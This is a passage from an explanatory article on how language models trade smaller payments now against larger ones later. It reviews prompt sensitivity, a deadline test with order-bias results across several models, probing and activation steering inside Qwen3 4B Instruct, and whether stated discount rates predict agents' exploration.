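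A model advising a user who can earn 4 per cent at a bank should recommend waiting for $105 in a year over taking $100 today, even if the user is impatient, because the user could borrow against the payment or draw on savings in the meantime. Implied rates of 4 to 6 per cent may reflect what a model has read about interest rates more than any patience of its own. The questions also don't specify inflation or the risk of non-payment. At 3 per cent inflation, $105 in a year buys only about 2 per cent more than $100 today.

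The wording of a prompt can also change a model's answers. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's choices change between a prompt that stresses the future and one that stresses the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt stressed the future, but they adjusted only partly to the identity and location of the person described. A single k estimated for such a model therefore depends partly on the prompt used.

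Some models may not have a single discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the sums and the delays under one neutral instruction. A consistent chooser should wait more often as the extra payment grows and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. This doesn't necessarily contradict the high reliability scores found by Fish and colleagues, who varied the sum at a few fixed delays and kept most offers close to ordinary interest rates. A model could treat those questions as familiar interest calculations and still choose erratically on other questions.

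### The deadline test

Most of these tests have no wrong answers, since a person may be as impatient as they like. Rios-Sialer and colleagues built a test that has some. They gave each of 30 models 960 prompts offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts stated a deadline by which the money had to be useful. If the deadline was one, two or five years away, the larger sum was the wrong choice because only the $20,000 would arrive in time.

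| Deadline | Qwen3 4B Instruct | Qwen3 4B, original version | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

The figures show how often each model chose the ten-year payment. About half the time, Qwen3 4B Instruct, the model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied most closely, chose a payment that would come after the deadline. With the deadline at two years, it picked whichever option was listed first rather than weighing two close options, so reversing the order reversed its answer every time. The size of the reward made almost no difference. The original version of the model depended less on order at two and five years but chose the late payment even more often.

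In 95 to 100 per cent of cases, several frontier models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose the payment that could arrive in time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models followed a simple rule, "under ten years, choose the short-term option", rather than working out which payment would arrive. But the larger payment always came after exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned correctly would also switch at ten years. The smaller Claude models did become sensitive to order when the deadline was 20 or 50 years, but both payments arrive in time in those cases, so this is a sign of unstable preferences rather than a failure to understand the deadline. Moving the larger payment to year four or seven would test whether the models follow the rule or work out which payment will arrive.

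Without a deadline, the order of the options made some averages misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment 94 per cent of the time when that option was listed second and 17 per cent when it was listed first, which averages to 55 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 4B Instruct preferred the ten-year payment in either order. That preference doesn't require much patience, since even $100,000 after ten years amounts to a return of about 18 per cent a year on the $20,000.

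Qwen3 4B Instruct thus consistently preferred the distant payment but could not tell what a deadline rules out. An operator who saw only the preference might mistake the model for a careful long-term planner.

### Reading and steering the preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the source of these choices inside Qwen3 4B Instruct. The model has 36 layers, which process the text one after another, and the numbers that each layer passes on are called activations. The researchers mainly used two methods, probes and activation patching. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether an option is short-term or long-term, so it shows only what information is present. In activation patching, they copied part of the activations from one prompt into the model's run on another and checked whether the choice changed, which shows whether those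 activations affect the answer.

The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99.2 per cent of the time. Patching and related methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, and one component of layer 24 had a particularly strong effect. At the end of the user's message, the activations were arranged by the length of the stated deadline, from seconds to centuries, but they separated the model's eventual choices only a few tokens later, at the start of the model's turn. The model therefore had detailed information about the deadline just before it gave an answer that did not take the deadline into account.

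These layers aren't specific to time. Another probe on the same region detected with about 95 per cent accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contained an earlier mistake.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the preference with activation steering. They took the direction in the activations that separates long-term from short-term options and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was running. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the layer where the probe measured the preference most accurately. At layer 22 and a strength of 50, the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one rose from about 1.2 to 4.0. At a strength of 60, the text became incoherent.

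Steering also affected open-ended advice. Another language model used a scale from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term) to rate answers to 13 neutral prompts, such as how a team should handle a major challenge. At layer 22, steering towards the long term raised the average rating by 2.2 points, and steering towards the short term lowered it by 4.0. The answers steered towards the long term used words such as "resilient" and "future-ready", while those steered towards the short term advised staying calm and dealing with urgent matters.

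The rater was instructed to look for words about time, among other things, and nobody checked its scores against human ratings. Some of the change may therefore be in vocabulary. A model can write "future-ready" more often without becoming more willing to give up something now for a larger benefit later. A stronger test would measure the model's switching points with and without steering.

### Answers and conduct

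Fish and colleagues regard their scores mainly as a way to rank models, and they leave open whether the implied interest rates apply in other settings. An agent working on a long task decides whether to run another test, tidy its code or gather more information before it commits to a plan, and it rarely chooses between payments on different dates.

The study's own data allow a rough check on whether a lower implied interest rate goes with more patient behaviour. In a separate test, agents had 100 rounds to find the best way to spend an equipment budget, learning from experience which products were effective. Trying a new plan is an investment, since it may turn out badly but can improve later rounds. Among the four reasoning models with both measurements, o4-mini had the lowest implied interest rate, 3.9 per cent, which would make it the most patient. But it tried fewer new plans than the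 other three on the two harder versions of the task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest rate, 11.3 per cent, yet it explored more than o4-mini and found the best plans overall.

Four models are too few to establish a relationship, and exploration is an imperfect measure of patience. Only the agent's best plan counted, so a bad round didn't lower the final score, although the standard instructions didn't make this explicit. Exploration can also depend on what the agent is told about the task. When Fish and colleagues told an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, that it had 100 rounds and that only the best plan would count, it explored less on the medium version and more on the hard one.

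A better experiment would build the trade-off into the agent's work. A coding agent could spend part of a fixed budget on tests that bring no benefit at first but save effort later. By varying the size of the saving and how long it takes to arrive, researchers could find the point at which the agent stops investing in tests, just as they find the switching point between two sums of money. They could then compare that point with the same agent's answers to the questionnaire.
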